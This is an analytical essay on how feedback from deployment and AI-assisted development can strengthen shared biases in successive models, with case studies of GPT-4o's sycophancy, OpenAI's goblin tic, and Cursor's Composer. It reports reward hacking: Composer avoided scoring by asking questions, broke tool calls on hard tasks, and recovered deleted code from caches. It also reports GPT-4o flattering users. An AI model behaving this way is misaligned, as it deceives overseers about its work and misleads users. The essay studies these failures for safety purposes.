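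Which habits this favours depends on how the variants differ. Suppose a variant's score is the sum of two independent parts, competence and style, with standard deviations across variants of 1 and 2 points. The highest-scoring of ten variants will on average be about 0.7 points above the mean in competence and 2.8 points above it in style. Selection raises each part in proportion to its variance, so style, with twice the spread, gains four times as much as competence. Variants of a single model probably have very similar competence, in which case a leaderboard ranks them mostly by style.

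Sales are a slower feedback channel, but they affect everything a company does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes OpenAI's revenue as growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's as growing tenfold, and notes that more revenue pays for more computing power. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another grows tenfold, and the faster one starts with 20% of their combined revenue, it has 42% a year later. If revenue roughly tracks use, every bias its models share then affects about twice as large a share of the two companies' combined use, including biases that no customer noticed.

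This is hitchhiking on a large scale, and it is nearly impossible to distinguish from chance because there are only a handful of companies and they differ in thousands of ways. A bias could spread because customers wanted it, because it came with something else they wanted, or because its developer had better salespeople. Growth rates also change quickly, so one year's advantage is weak evidence of lasting selection.

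Business customers that keep all their conversations out of training still help determine, through their purchases, which developer can afford the next large model. A bank's decision to renew its contract can also reflect collective effects that a filter on single conversations would miss, such as whether the assistant made a whole department's software easier to maintain. But the developer can't tell from one renewal decision a year which of the model's dispositions led to it.

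### Models that help build their successors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. An agent inside the company might write training code, run experiments, prepare data or design the tests that later models must pass. For a shared bias, which of the agent's choices go unchecked matters more than how fast the work progresses. Speed is the usual focus when people discuss this delegation as recursive self-improvement.

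The most detailed outside evidence is about speed. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

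METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when the comparison included models from other developers.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Yet on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google's AI laboratory, regarded recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both can be right if AI speeds up many steps but the slowest step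 still limits the overall pace. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two reports.

Neither METR's assessment nor Google's finding on acceleration shows whether a new model inherits the biases of the models that helped build it. Inherited biases could grow, shrink or stay the same as progress speeds up. They could also be passed on when progress is slow, because a single AI-written dataset can transmit a bias without saving anyone much time.

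METR had access to evidence that might help show which training decisions an AI made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and benchmark scores for internal models. But METR was estimating acceleration, not tracing decisions, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't use the published version to trace those decisions.

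OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly tracks how much the company's researchers use coding agents, how many lines of code change and how many experiments they run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, which are mostly capability benchmarks, may miss wider consequences, such as whether people can still oversee the research as it speeds up. Inherited dispositions would also be worth measuring.

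A coding assistant could pass on its preference for a library by writing the tests for its successor's training exercises. Suppose it writes 55% of the tests for library A and the rest for library B, and a test written for one library wrongly rejects one in ten correct solutions that use the other. Correct solutions with A then pass 95.5% of the time, and those with B pass 94.5%. If the developer trains only on solutions that pass, A's share rises from 55% to 55.3%. The next model writes slightly more of its tests for A, so the advantage grows, and after about 50 rounds A reaches 90%.

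If the first assistant had written 45% of its tests for A, the same process would have spread B. Neither the libraries' merits nor what happens to users affects which library spreads. The tests also look objective because each solution either passes or fails.

A company could test for this effect directly by giving the same research task to two models with known, opposite preferences, training a small model on each one's work, and comparing the results. This would separate the influence of the AI doing the research from everything else that changes between generations. It would also take fairly little compute, since it doesn't require training a full-sized successor.

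### What holds the channels back

Companies mention filtering more than any other safeguard, and it works best on examples that are individually bad. A preference for A is harder to filter out because each file that uses A may be good code, so a filter that checks one file at a time may keep them all. Detecting the bias requires counting how many files use A and how many use the alternatives.

Developers also pay people to write new material. OpenAI, for example, worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real-world knowledge work. Such examples can serve as reference data in areas where the web has little relevant material, provided that the professionals write them without an AI assistant.

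A written specification, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, gives graders a standard that doesn't change when user ratings do. If users begin to reward flattery, a grader that applies a rule against it can still penalize it. But a specification can't cover every choice of software library or phrasing. Where it leaves room for judgment, the grader relies on its own dispositions, and if the grader is a model, those may be the dispositions the developer wants to check.

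Verifiable rewards come from checks a computer can run, such as testing code or verifying a proof. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro with reinforcement learning methods that can use problem-solving and theorem-proving data, where such checks are often possible. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how appealing the proof is, so this kind of training is a strong defence against selection for approval, but it offers little protection against a bias that doesn't affect the result. If solutions with A and B both pass, they earn the same reward, and the 55% stays as it was. A fault in A would lower the reward only if the tests in training could trigger it.

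Release tests give people a last chance to stop a model before release. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers misuse, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and includes outside testing and an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. These tests target serious dangers, so a model with a mild preference for one software library would almost certainly pass them.

A test's value also depends on what happens after a model fails it. Suppose a test wrongly passes a harmful model one time in ten. If the developer keeps adjusting and retesting the model without fixing the underlying problem, and the errors are independent, the chance that it passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Repeated testing then helps select models whose problems the test misses. Developers could avoid most of this by keeping some tests from the team that adjusts the model and using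 each of those tests only once.

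## Three documented cases of feedback into training

Company accounts describe three cases where training strengthened a habit the developers did not want. An update made GPT-4o flatter its users, later OpenAI models put goblins in their metaphors, and the coding model Composer learned to avoid work that might get a bad score.

A full example of the loop would have five links. All copies of a model share a bias, the developer records a result of that bias in deployment, the next model trains on the result, the bias gets stronger, and the cycle repeats. The table shows which links each account supports.

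| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Creature words, 2025–26 | Composer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | Flattery and agreement | Goblins and similar creatures in metaphors | Broken tool calls, avoided edits |
| Result recorded in deployment | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | None (the reward came from inside training) | Users' reactions to the model's work |
| Training on that result | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stronger bias | Yes, though other changes may have contributed | Yes, over several models | Yes, until developers changed the reward |
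| Repetition | One documented update | Yes, through reused training outputs | As often as every five hours |

### A new reward for GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night as a stopgap. On Monday it began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

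OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one update. This time the changes included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It does not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight the new thumbs-up signal had.

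Changes that are harmless separately can easily do this in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below a plain one, while user ratings score it 5 points above. If ratings have 10% of the total weight, the flattering answer is 1.3 points behind overall. A change that raises their weight to 20% still leaves it 0.6 points behind, so the change looks safe. Two such changes raise the weight to 30%, which puts the flattering answer 0.1 points ahead, and training then favors flattery.

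OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on stored test questions, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions. User approval therefore influenced both the training reward and the decision to release. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained for approval, since behaviour that earns thumbs-ups in training will probably earn them in the test too.

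OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published first, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models, whereas the longer account presents the rating-based reward as new in this update. Both can be true if earlier models learned from ratings in some other way. In that case, user feedback had already entered training before this update, but OpenAI has documented only this instance.

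### The candidate called HH

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds a good deal to the company's version.

OpenAI's engineers had made many slightly different candidates for the April update. The company used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful, then A/B tested those with some users. Users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI chose it because of its performance figures. In its own account, OpenAI doesn't mention daily returns as a point in HH's favour.

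Return visits can reward effects that ratings miss. A thumbs-up applies to one response, while a decision to come back the next day may depend on all of a person's experience with the chatbot so far. If each tester keeps the same variant for the whole test, the comparison can favour a variant because people grow attached to it over several days. But choosing once from a handful of candidates can shape a model's behaviour far less than the thousands of adjustments made in training.

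The rollback did not remove the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG also makes the cause harder to identify. If the March version already flattered people too much, the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI introduced in April can't be the whole explanation. The employees who examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, and OpenAI says that ratings probably amplified the shift. To measure how much the ratings contributed, the company would have to train the same update without them and compare the two models, but it has not published such a comparison.

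Still, the thumbs-up signal passes the test for pursuit, which a fixed bias fails, because the same signal would have pushed the model away from flattery if users had disliked it. We can't tell from one update whether further rounds would have made the flattery worse, because public complaints interrupted the process within days. Those complaints were a second source of feedback, from a different sample of people. The A/B testers had liked HH, but many of OpenAI's most vocal users hated it.

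OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

Some users found the new model cold, however. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people and declared a "Code Orange". He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that daily use became a reward in training, but it can still influence a model if managers use it to decide which changes to build and which candidate to release.

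### Goblins in the training data

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also said it would let users choose among several default personalities. The second case came from a personality it later offered, called Nerdy.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to November 2025, when GPT-5.1 came out, or possibly earlier. Users had complained that the new model was overfamiliar, so the company searched the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

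These figures have no baseline. A 175% rise could take a word from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses, which nobody would notice, or from 4 to 11 per hundred. OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time.

Mentions of creatures rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most came from the Nerdy personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response without that personality. The personality's prompt included a request for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

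To see whether training had contributed, staff used Codex to examine outputs that models had written during reinforcement learning. They compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher. The comparison is useful because methods such as GRPO also compare attempts at the same task. However, the percentage measures how often the reward favoured creatures, not by how much.

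Even a very slight taste for goblins could have had this effect. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a weakness in how GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts at a task are all correct and earn 1 point each, and one of them gets an extra 0.01 for style. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as for a lone success among seven failures. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason, which reduces the advantage to less than 0.01. OpenAI hasn't revealed whether its method includes the division, so this is only a possible explanation.

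### How the habit spread to other models

The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy outputs during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the prompt. The same weights produce both kinds of output, so a habit that training strengthens under one prompt can easily appear under another.

The habit could then spread further because rollouts from reinforcement learning became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made a model more likely to write about creatures in its next rollouts. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

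GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an unwanted trait growing from one released model to the next. However, GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have affected it directly as well as through old outputs, which makes this an imperfect test of inheritance.

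None of the reward in this case came from the outside world. The Nerdy reward would still have favoured goblins if every user had given them a thumbs-down. The process selected for the bias of a scoring system inside the company, and training on the resulting outputs copied and spread that bias.

Complaints from users and employees led OpenAI to look for the cause. It retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measured rise, and removed both the reward and the training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to limit the creature words. Corrections this slow leave time for at least one more model to learn the habit.

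Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that the published investigation has no absolute rates, confidence intervals or breakdown by type of task. It also doesn't show how much the Nerdy prompt, the reward, the fine-tuning data and people imitating the model's style each contributed to the effect. Imitation would be a real deployment loop if users picked up the word from ChatGPT and published it, and a later model trained on their text. OpenAI gives no evidence for or against that.

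Bogdanovici also expects a model without goblins to develop another stylistic marker. As with the banned default library, this would be a serious concern if OpenAI had only filtered out the words, but it also removed the reward, which makes a replacement less likely. The raccoons and pigeons suggest that the reward favoured whimsical images more than any particular word, so a word filter alone would probably have missed some of its effects.

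### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is a coding model that works inside Cursor's editor. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains the model on the behaviour of real users. One cycle works like this:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards.
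3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the new version shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it and begins again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from the same model that Cursor is training, or nearly the same one. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

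This loop has all the steps that the GPT-4o update had, and it repeats. But it isn't the main source of Composer's abilities. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, explains that a model must already be good before users will work with it and give feedback. Cursor therefore first teaches it to reason and use tools in simulated coding environments. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied infrastructure for the training, calls learning from users "the cherry on top".

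Dzhulgakov also describes a problem with assigning credit. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so training can compare the attempts. A real user sees only one attempt, so training has to compare different sessions, as it does with thumbs ratings. Cursor uses large batches, which average out random differences between users and requests but not systematic ones.

Cassano says that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's work, but he declined to give details of the reward used in simulated training. The post by Jackson and colleagues reports some of the company's measurements from an A/B test of Composer 1.5. After this training, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

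These are modest improvements in things users plausibly care about. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error, and it doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The first measure could also improve without any improvement in the code. Suppose a model makes 80 safe edits, of which 90% survive, and 20 risky edits, of which half survive, so 82% survive overall. If the model makes only 10 risky edits instead, the survival rate rises to 86%, but users get five fewer edits that they want to keep.

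### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Something similar to this example happened when Composer was trained. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. A question produced no code, so it couldn't earn a bad score for code. Asking is sometimes the right response to an unclear request, but the model edited less and less, and Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing falls steeply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. They don't give dates that would show whether the A/B test came before or after the change.

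They also don't describe the "quirk" in the reward that kept the incentive from reversing. One simple reward that would behave this way compares each edit with the current average and treats questions as neutral. Suppose edits' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average is 50%, so training discourages the half of edits below it. The remaining edits average 75%, and half of them fall below that new average. Each round halves the number of edits, even though the edits it removes are better than those removed in the round before.

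The other trick involved tool calls, the commands a coding agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

Training can strengthen a behaviour by ignoring it. Suppose attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time, and a success scores 1 and a failure −1. The average attempt scores −0.4, so training makes attempts less likely. The probability they lose has to shift to other outputs, which can include broken calls because those are never punished. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the −0.4 average for an honest attempt.

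Jackson and colleagues describe the model as breaking calls deliberately, but training could have reinforced the behavior without a deliberate plan, as long as broken calls sometimes occurred by accident on hard tasks. Either way, both tricks let the model avoid being scored on work that might fail. This pattern fits reward optimization rather than a fixed preference for asking questions. The preference disappeared, or at least stabilized, once Cursor changed what the reward measured.

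### Do real users make cheating harder?

Cursor argues that learning from real users gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward but makes it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and object when the model doesn't do it. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This is correct but offers little reassurance, because a model can exploit a reward only where the reward fails to capture what users want.

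Neither of Cursor's own examples supports the claim very well. Cursor discarded the sessions with broken tool calls, so users' complaints in those sessions could not have affected training. Users could see when the model asked a clarifying question instead of making an edit, but the question could seem reasonable to them. Only someone looking at thousands of sessions could see that the model had begun to ask too many. Staff stopped that trend through monitoring. The post doesn't mention how Cursor found the broken calls.

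Staff used similar means to find cheating in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which an agent deleted a feature from a working program and the model had to write it again. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of an outside library. AI monitoring tools helped the team discover both. During the simulated training of Composer 2, the team noticed that the model had begun writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, or using only the terminal and ignoring its other tools. The team then added rewards to discourage these habits.

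Cursor's view still has some merit. Some tricks work only in artificial tasks, such as recovering a deleted copy of the requested feature, because a programmer who asks for a new feature has no such copy. According to Cassano, models can also sometimes detect that they are in a simulation and then behave differently than they do with users. Training on real sessions removes that difference. Users also have good reason to object when a trick produces code that obviously doesn't work.

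The advantage depends on whether the user notices the problem in time, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Users may also like the behaviour that developers want to prevent. Actual users rewarded GPT-4o's flattery, and actual users approved it in A/B tests. The public exposed the problem within a weekend, much faster than OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, but did so through complaints on social media. The ratings that fed the reward had favoured the flattery.

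A fair test would train two copies of a model, one in simulation and the other on interactions with users, with the same known flaw in both rewards. Researchers could then measure how much and for how long each copy exploits the flaw before anyone intervenes. Cursor has not published such a test. Its two examples mainly show that developers can fix a reward when they track the right statistic, and editing rates are much easier to track than the quality of advice or the reliability of code a year later.

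Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. People would then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, which should make some tricks harder. But there would also be fewer judgements to learn from, and it would be harder to tell which of the agent's many decisions deserved credit. Cursor partly addressed the credit problem for Composer 2.5 by inserting short hints at the points in a simulated session where the model could have done better.

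### What later versions kept

Although the loop runs every five hours, its changes to the weights have probably not accumulated from one version of Composer to the next. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so neither started from the weights of the version before it, which held whatever that version had learned from users. Habits could still have passed between versions through training data, and the engineers certainly still knew from experience which rewards go wrong.

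outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) records a fault in the Composer 2.5 service on 5 November, more than five months after that version came out. One update every five hours would allow more than 750 rounds within that one version. Cursor hasn't revealed how many updates it released, or whether Composer 2.5 learned from users at that pace.

Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, as it announced on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). In the announcement, it promises stronger models but doesn't mention real-time learning. In May, Cursor had written that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using both companies' data and training techniques. In July, Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported on the first joint model. If the companies' data include users' reactions in the editor, the preferences of people who write code could influence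 a model that others use for very different things.

The editor also offers models from other companies. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models after the takeover but reached a new agreement with SpaceX in December, the same week SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around how its models and their outputs can be used. If those protections restrict training on the outputs, they block one way the habits of OpenAI's models could reach Grok.
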